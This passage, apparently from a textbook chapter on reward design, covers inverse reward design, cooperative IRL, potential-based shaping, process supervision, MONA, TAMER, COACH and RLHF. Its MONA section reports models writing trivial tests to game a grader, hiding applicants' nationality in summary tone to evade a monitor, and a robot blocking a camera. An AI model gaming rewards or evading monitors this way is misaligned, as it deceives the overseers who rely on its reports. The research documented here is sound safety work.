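Designers write a reward with certain test settings in mind. The reward is good evidence of what they want in those settings, but poor evidence about anything the settings lacked. If the cup robot's designers tested it in a room with no vase, a reward that subtracts 5 for a broken vase would have produced the same behaviour as one with no such penalty. The robot should therefore treat both as equally plausible, even though the designers wrote down only the second.

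The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the test setting. For each candidate set of true weights w, the robot computes

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward, and φ̃ is the feature totals it would collect in the test setting by following that reward. The product w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward, and β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designers could have written, and it keeps the formula from favouring candidates that score everything highly. Computing Z exactly requires solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. As a shortcut, the robot can work out how it would behave in the test setting, treat that behaviour as if the designers had demonstrated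 it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

The robot also has to plan differently. Suppose it meets something unfamiliar on the floor, and stepping on it is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises the average reward walks over the object to shorten its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route whose worst plausible reward is highest, so it goes around the object.

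They tested this in a simulated world of dirt, grass and targets, where the designer forgot that lava might exist. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through lava on the test maps, while one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted usually avoided it. In another version, two sensors gave the same readings on every training square, but one of them read lava as a target. The robot that treated the reward as evidence headed for the target that both sensors recognised. It also avoided lava when it had no lava sensor, provided the designer's reward used the raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

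A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things as readily as bad ones, so it would pass up a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. They did not test their method with human designers, and it fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

Later work tried to make the designer's job easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each test setting, and the robot infers one true reward from all of them. The designer therefore doesn't have to find a single reward that works everywhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the true reward come from any set of candidates over which the robot can feasibly update its beliefs, rather than only from weighted sums of features.

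### Teaching as a joint game

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches coffee-making poorly, because they don't stop to show where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. The robot therefore does best by learning about the reward, and the person by helping it learn. The robot aims to satisfy the person's desires without taking them on as its own, so if the person wants coffee, it aims for the person to have coffee rather than wanting some for itself.

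The best demonstration may not be the most efficient one. For example, suppose a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. The person values each paperclip at 0.49 and each staple at 0.51.

The person's most valuable output would be two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that the person prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's output. The values of a paperclip and a staple sum to 1, and in the best joint strategy the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between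 about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if a paperclip were worth exactly 0.5.

The same effect appeared in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. An expert's demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. An instructive demonstration also visited the other rewarding places, and robots that learned from it performed significantly better. They did best when they assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable. As in the vase table, if the robot assumes a perfect demonstrator, too many rewards explain the same behaviour.

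Designers should therefore expect people to teach, even when the robot's software assumes plain expert behaviour. Finding the best joint strategy is much harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the search by showing that this strategy depends only on the current situation and the robot's belief about the reward. But their calculation relies on the person and robot agreeing on a plan in advance, which the researchers acknowledged was unrealistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including a cooking task in which the person sometimes waits. Waiting achieves nothing by itself, but picking an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. Even these games were far simpler than real tasks.

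### Corrections, stops and other choices

People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrations. They push a robot's arm aside or reach for the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover most of this evidence. It treats whatever the person does as a choice c from a set of options C:

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C)

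Here r is the reward for a whole trajectory. Since a shove or a button press has no reward of its own, the function ψ maps each option to the robot behaviour it leads to. To use a new kind of evidence, the designers have to specify what else the person could have done and how each option maps to robot behaviour.

| What the person does | The options | The robot behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
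| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | The chosen trajectory |
| Gives a demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The demonstrated trajectory |
| Pushes the robot | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward or punishment | The robot's path if rewarded, or the path the person expected if punished |

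Suppose the owners always choose the better option, and the cup robot is about to knock over the vase. If they push the robot onto the six-step route, the penalty c for breaking the vase must be above about 0.2, since otherwise the detour isn't worthwhile. If they switch the robot off, the cup never arrives and the return is zero. They would do this only if the short route's return, 9.61 − 0.98c, were negative. That requires c to be above 9.8, so a stop is much stronger evidence of a large penalty than a push.

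The reasoning fails if the designers have the options wrong. Perhaps the owners meant to restart the robot a moment later, in which case they gave up little by stopping it, and the stop is only weak evidence about the vase. Jeon and colleagues warn that unstated options are easy to get wrong, and that a robot with a bad model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written. They also point out that the type of feedback is a choice. If the owners could have pushed the robot but switched it off instead, that is further evidence about what they wanted.

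A robot can also use the formula to estimate how much each type of feedback would reduce its uncertainty, then request the most informative type. In the experiments, demonstrations worked best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons worked better later, for fine adjustments.

### MAVRL: combining types of feedback

When pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities, so in principle it can combine any mixture of evidence. In practice, the calculation is too slow for most tasks. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) made it faster by training one neural network to estimate the reward for each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. The network learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. Each type has its own formula linking it to the reward, so nobody has to set the weight of a rating relative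 to a demonstration by hand. On small grid worlds, the method took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard sampling method.

Maps of the inferred rewards show what each type of evidence contributes. Demonstrations reduced the network's uncertainty along the expert's path but not elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the map but could lead to inferred rewards that were too high in places the robot often passed through. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified the areas to avoid.

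Baur and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds and three standard control tasks, using simulated feedback. A score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than random. When each type of feedback had its own allowance, the combination of all four types scored between 93.5 and 100 on every task. But the combination also had more feedback in total than any single type, so they ran a second test in which every combination had the same total number of pieces of feedback. In that test, they searched for the best way to divide that total among the types.

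| Task | Best single type | Demonstrations and ratings | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100 (any) | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 | 112.4 |

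With equal budgets, using all four types of feedback never clearly beat the best single type, and on two of the grids it did worse, probably because spreading 64 pieces of feedback over four types left too little of each. Demonstrations and ratings worked well together on two grids but not on the third. Many of the grid scores have standard errors of about ten points, so small differences between them mean little. The right mixture depends on the task, and a designer with a limited budget may do better with one or two well-chosen types than with a little of all four.

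Combining types of feedback helped more when some of the feedback was bad. Baur and colleagues corrupted one type at a time without giving the network any sign of it. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, again with separate allowances, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. When the demonstrator was much more erratic than the network assumed, the combination kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other.

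## Scoring the steps as well as the result

The best argument for evaluation checkpoints is that they can distinguish a sound method from a lucky or dishonest one, which a final score cannot. They also help locate mistakes. If a robot takes 40 steps and drops the cup, a good score at step 20 narrows the search to the second half.

Language models usually receive a score only for the finished response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical reward as zero at every intermediate step, followed by a single score at the end.

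### A bonus for progress

The simplest checkpoint is a bonus that a program pays automatically. Suppose the robot now has to take the cup to a second room. It passes through the doorway at step 2 and delivers the cup at step 4, for the usual reward of 10. To encourage progress, the designers pay it an extra 1 each time it enters the second room. A robot that goes straight there and delivers the cup gets

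0.99² + 10 × 0.99⁴ = 0.98 + 9.61 ≈ 10.6

But the robot can also step back through the doorway and enter again every two steps, without ever delivering the cup:

0.99² + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁶ + … = 0.9801 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 49.3

A well-trained robot therefore carries the cup in and out of the room forever. Shrinking the bonus prevents this only if the bonus falls below about 0.2, because each extra loop delays the delivery by two steps, which reduces the value of its reward of 10 by about 2%.

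The boat race mentioned earlier is a real example of this. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a game that most people understand as a race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

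In an earlier case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Their paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, explains that they first rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

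### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to take the bonus back when the robot retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designers give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the situation is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory of T steps that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses add up as follows:

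γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = [γ²Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₀)] + [γ³Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ⁺¹Φ(s_T) − γΦ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The designers set the potential to zero where the task ends, which removes the final state's term. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks that term to zero. Only −γΦ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the same policy remains optimal.

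For the cup robot, let the potential be 1 in the second room and 0 elsewhere, including after delivery. Entering the room now earns a reward of 0.99, and leaving it brings a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.99 and the two cancel exactly. Looping forever gives a return of 0, and going straight to deliver the cup gives 9.61, as it did before the designers added any bonus.

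Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a bonus may still work if the designer knows the environment well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the boat race as an example in which such a bonus changed the best policy.

The guarantee holds for any potential, but some potentials help more than others. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the highest expected return the robot could get from each situation, because the robot then only has to look one step ahead. Nobody knows those values before training, so designers estimate them. In one grid world, where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, the estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the learner had to collect four numbered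 flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there took account of how many flags the learner had collected, which provided a checkpoint bonus that cannot cause looping.

Many learners keep an estimate of the return from each action and update it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that a learner that receives such bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but has the potential built into its initial estimates. The bonus therefore works as a good first guess at the returns and adds little to the goal.

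It also means that shaping cannot keep the robot from breaking the vase. Suppose the designers lower the potential by 5 once the vase is broken. The robot loses 4.95 when it breaks the vase, but it has recovered the full loss by the time it delivers the cup and the potential returns to zero. The short route still returns 9.61 and the detour 9.41. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it cannot correct a wrong final reward, because any score that protects the vase must change which policy is best.

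### Process supervision

Process supervision is meant to change what the system learns. Someone judges each step of a solution on its merits, and the system trains on those judgements. Much of the early research used mathematics problems, where a step is roughly a line of working.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They argued that people have to understand a step to approve it, which may also help them notice when a system uses deceptive or unethical means to get a good result. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that were then difficult for language models. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty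 step. The second kind of error matters for safety because an automatic check on the answer will miss it.

The study compared two kinds of reward model, both of which score a solution after every step. The first learned from outcomes, with all of a solution's steps counted as correct if its final answer was right and as incorrect otherwise. The second, a process reward model, learned from human labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning, the data contained 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

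The policy generated 96 solutions to each question. The researchers then chose the most common final answer or, if they used a reward model, the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. They also trained some policies by reinforcement learning, either on correct final answers or on the solutions or steps that a reward model scored highest.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
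|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
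| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two majority-vote rows support the case for checkpoints, since checking only final answers would have missed a difference in reasoning. The model trained on final answers got about as many answers right as the model trained on human solutions, but almost a fifth of its right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with about a ninth of the other model's.

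The reward model trained only on final-answer labels did about as well as the one trained on human step labels. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Reinforcement learning on its scores cut faulty reasoning to 5.5%, even for a policy that had seen only five worked examples. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. The small differences in the table's last four rows mean little because raters often disagreed. The 3.5% figure could be anything from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one or both raters had to find a fault.

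The next year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of supervision again on a much larger scale, using MATH, a harder set of problems. Its best process reward model was trained on 800,000 human step labels, about eighty times as many as in the earlier study, and helped a language model solve 78% of a representative subset of the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a review from the same year, puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues also found that labelling was more effective with active learning, which selects the solutions that are most useful to label.

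The earlier study had found little difference in final answers. The change may be due to harder problems, since a long solution has more places to go wrong, or to the extra labels.

### Cheaper step labels

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements, so later researchers looked for substitutes. Yang and colleagues describe methods that derive step labels from outcomes. A model takes a solution up to a given step and completes it many times, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If eight in ten completions succeed from step 3 but only one in ten from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. Producing these labels takes only computing time, but the survey cites evidence that they are often worse than human labels. A capable model may recover from a bad step, so the step gets a good score.

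*LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It uses these labels to train a verifier that scores proofs written in ordinary language, so the proofs don't have to be translated into Lean first. The labels are easier to produce in large numbers than expert annotations and have a firmer basis than another model's output, but they are available only where a formal checker exists.

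### Milestones and rubrics for long tasks

An agent that works on a company's code for several hours takes many actions that are neither right nor wrong in themselves. Opening a file, for example, may be useful or a waste of time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from mathematics, and notes that process reward models for agents have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome.

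Designers can instead reward milestones, or intermediate results, or write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents looping, but milestone rewards can still change which plan earns the most. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for repairing a fault and 0.5 for each of three milestones: reproducing the fault, finding the file responsible, and writing a patch that runs. One plan always reaches all three milestones but never repairs the fault. A riskier plan reaches all three and repairs the fault half the time, and otherwise achieves nothing. Ignoring discounting, the first plan earns 1.5 and the second averages half of 2.5, or 1.25, so training favours the first plan even though it never repairs the fault.

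Potential-based shaping would remove the problem by subtracting the milestone rewards when the task ends. The first plan would then return 0 and the second 0.5, as they would without milestones. This suits designers who want milestones only to guide learning. If they value a half-finished repair for itself, they have to let the agent keep some of the reward and decide how much half a repair is worth.

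Milestones also need a reliable judge. A process reward model is one candidate, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on its scores can exploit its quirks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with what it calls a contract. Each basic operation in a program declares its input and output types, and an automatic check confirms that the step complied. This requires no step labels and leaves no learned score for the policy to inflate. However, a type check could confirm that a step returned a list of dates even if the dates were wrong.

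*ProcessLight* (2026) uses something closer to a rubric. It trains a language model to control traffic signals and scores the claims the model makes in reaching a decision. Software extracts the claims from the text, compares their meaning with reference claims, and checks them against the observed traffic. This scoring can penalise a good decision that is based on a false description of the junction, which a score for traffic flow alone would miss.

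To test the scoring, the researchers sampled 100 situations, had the model respond eight times to each, and asked an AI judge to assess every stage in three separate runs. All three stages were highly accurate, which is evidence that the software applies the rubric properly, but not that the reference claims cover everything that matters at a junction.

### MONA

Even if every step earns a perfect mark, the agent may still be exploiting the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the step scores together, so it favours an early action that makes later scores easier to earn, even if the action doesn't help with the task. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. It requires at least two steps, neither of which would have earned the high return without the other, and the overseer may see nothing wrong with either one.

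MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

Under MONA it learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training is myopic, meaning that later rewards do not influence which earlier action the system chooses, so the overseer supplies the foresight. The system can therefore learn a long plan as long as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea, but it gains nothing by preparing an exploit that the overseer has not understood. The idea builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on approval.

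If the overseer's estimates were perfect, they would serve the same purpose as the ideal potential in shaping, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA would then find the best policy for the whole task. They also proved that if the approval is the return an expert would expect to get from that point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert, while plain imitation can at best match the expert. But errors in the approval do more harm than errors in a potential, because they change what the system does. A bad potential only slows learning, since its effects cancel out over the trajectory.

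Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google language model, on two-step tasks and gave both methods the same step scores.

In the first experiment, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, it wrote varied tests and code that sorted the list. The MONA model earned a lower score in training but did much better on hidden, high-quality tests.

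In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

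Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit while rarely triggering the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and as worrying for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

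The third experiment tested longer sequences in a grid world. A robot received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the attempt as soon as it detected a box going in, so the intended return was a little under 1. But the robot could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box would add another 1 to the return, while even twenty extra steps would subtract only 0.2. The robot trained with MONA learned to push in a single box. As the researchers let training take more future steps into account, blocking the camera became more common. MONA also removed the habit from a robot that began training by always blocking the camera, so the method can work even after a robot has discovered the trick.

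The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The robot had to look more steps ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a setting at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera. But the researchers had calculated the accurate approval from the behaviour they wanted, which is rarely possible outside a toy world.

The language-model tests also have limits that weaken the conclusions they can support. In the programming test, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn. In the loan test, they once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. The monitor therefore probably didn't teach the model to hide it. Another experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers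 had expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the bidders to collude, but the collusion never became stable.

MONA works only if the approval reflects how good a plan seems in advance. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based the approval on the decision a separate, fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back, because the trained model learned to influence the fixed one through tone. Some of the step labels described above score a step by how often its continuations succeed. This makes the approval depend on outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out such methods. Yet step scores for long agent tasks usually come from outcomes, and these tasks also offer the most opportunity for a multi-step hack.

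MONA also does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

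A system protected in this way will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. MONA's protection would also have been unnecessary in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and for cases where even a low rate of undetected failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

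## Putting a person in the training loop

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify or demonstrate. Nobody has a formula for a good backflip or can show a one-legged robot how to do one, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. This is the best argument for live feedback, in which a person judges or corrects the system while it learns. That person can also respond to failures that nobody foresaw.

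The main obstacle is the amount of human time required. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to judge. Every method of live feedback therefore has to learn from a small amount of human input, and several do so by training a model to predict the person's judgements.

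### Praise and blame

In a method called TAMER, a trainer watches the system act and gives it rewards and punishments. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe how it works:

1. The trainer presses one key for reward (+1) or another for punishment (−1). Because people take time to react, the program credits the signal to actions from a fraction of a second earlier.
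2. Supervised learning fits a model that predicts the trainer's signal for each action in each situation.
3. The system takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

TAMER ignores all future reward, so the trainer has to think ahead for it, much as the overseer does under MONA. Letting the system plan ahead would save the trainer effort, because praise for reaching the goal would also encourage the steps before it. Knox and Stone found that this often fails because people give too much praise. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers were teaching programs that could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

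Suppose the cup robot's trainer gives it praise worth an average of 0.5 per step while it circles the room. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 50. Delivering the cup ends the task and the praise, so a robot that plans ahead will keep circling unless the trainer gives a very large reward for delivery. The bonus for entering the second room had the same fault, but here the reward comes from a well-meaning person.

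Knox and Stone trained new learners on 19 models of human reward, taken from people who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. But the original trainers had been teaching short-sighted learners and might have behaved differently with far-sighted ones. In a second experiment, 42 people each taught a robot to cross a small maze, with discount factors ranging from 0 to 1. The trainers adapted, and most of those teaching the most far-sighted robots gave more punishment than reward. Even so, 35 of the 42 created at least one loop that earned net praise, and robots reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose.

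Stalling became much less common when the researchers made the task continue after the goal. The robot returned to the start and could earn more praise there, so it no longer lost praise by finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, robots then learned the maze about as well as short-sighted ones, and they also learned something about the goal. When the researchers blocked the best path after training, 9 of 19 successful robots with this discount factor found another way to the goal, while none with a discount factor below 0.9 did. But the maze had only 30 squares, so the program could recalculate the value of every square many times per step. When it concentrated on nearby squares, as programs for large tasks usually must, excess praise caused trouble again. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical use at the time.

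### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER also assumes that people judge an action the same way regardless of how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Depending on the group, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds. In the third, it behaved acceptably for every group. Participants rated its steps from −50 to 50. For the same first step in the third round, the median rating was +24 if the dog had behaved badly before, −23.5 if acceptably and −18 if well.

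People therefore seem to judge whether an action is better or worse than usual. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

advantage of an action = expected return after that action − expected return of the current policy

Suppose breaking the vase carries a penalty of 5, so the short route returns 4.71 and the detour 9.41. If the robot takes the detour 10% of the time, its average return is 5.18, and the detour has an advantage of 4.23 over that average. If it takes the detour 90% of the time, the average rises to 8.94 and the advantage falls to 0.47. The formula therefore matches the behavior of a trainer who praises the detour less as the robot takes it more often.

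MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around this idea. It has no reward model and uses the feedback f to adjust the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Praise moves the policy in that direction and blame moves it the other way. If the trainer stops giving feedback, f is zero and the policy does not change. Under TAMER, by contrast, fading praise lowers the action's predicted reward, which can make the learner stop a good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

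COACH still depends on how people choose to give feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed feedback that expresses a reward, an advantage or the desired policy, and found that COACH can perform poorly with all three. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with each type.

### Comparisons

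A person who compares two clips of behaviour doesn't have to decide how much praise either one deserves. To turn such choices into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the total rewards that the reward model gives to clips A and B. This is the choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning with two options and β set to 1. The prediction depends only on the gap r_A − r_B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is 50% when the gap is 0, about 88% when it is 2, and about 98% when it is 4.

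Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. If people prefer the detour to the broken vase 88% of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 2. If they always prefer the detour, the data put no upper limit on the gap, so the size of the vase penalty remains ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

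Adding the same amount to every step's reward also does not change the predictions if the clips are equally long, so the researchers shifted the rewards to average zero. The amount added can matter in a task that ends at the goal, because a bonus for every step would encourage stalling, just as excess praise does.

Their method runs three processes at once:

- The policy attempts the task, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
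- The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
- Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

To choose useful pairs of clips, the program trains several reward models and shows the person the pairs on which their predictions differ most. This difference was only a rough guide to which comparisons would be useful, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way made results worse.

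| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Learned a good deal in most games, and matched or beat training on the true reward in some |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Learned the trick from less than an hour of human time |

The true reward in the first two rows is the one built into each task, which the learner never saw. Most of the people comparing clips were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and a typical comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the policy did better than one trained in the same way on comparisons generated from the game's score. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps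 because short clips of that game are confusing.

### The RLHF pipeline for language models

Developers of chatbots use the same idea to compare whole responses. The standard version of RLHF has five steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses gives the model a reasonable starting point.
2. The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer.
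3. Developers train a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single score for a prompt and response.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise that score, minus a KL penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model.
5. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat steps 2 to 4.

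Unlike fine-tuning alone, RLHF lets people improve responses that they could not have written. But it trains the policy to score well on a reward model, which can reproduce its evaluators' mistakes and becomes less reliable when the policy is optimised hard against it.

### Repairing a written reward

Designers may already have a reward that is mostly right. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called ITERS that keeps this reward and adds penalties where a person objects. After a period of training, the program shows the person its ten highest-scoring attempts, where reward hacking is most likely to appear. The person marks a stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the objection, for example by pointing to a robot's repeated turns.

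The explanation lets the program get more training data from each mark. The program generates 10,000 variations of the marked stretch that preserve what the person objected to and randomise the rest. A neural network learns from these variations to predict how often the person would mark any stretch, and training resumes with that prediction as a penalty.

ITERS corrected faulty rewards in three simulated tasks. It needed an average of 3 marked stretches to stop a robot from turning on the spot, about 4 to limit a shop's weekly orders, and 123 to stop a car from changing lanes too often. However, a program supplied all the feedback and always marked the right behaviour and gave the right explanation. The researchers also had to tune the size of the penalty by hand, because too large a penalty could also discourage good actions.

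### Blocking disasters

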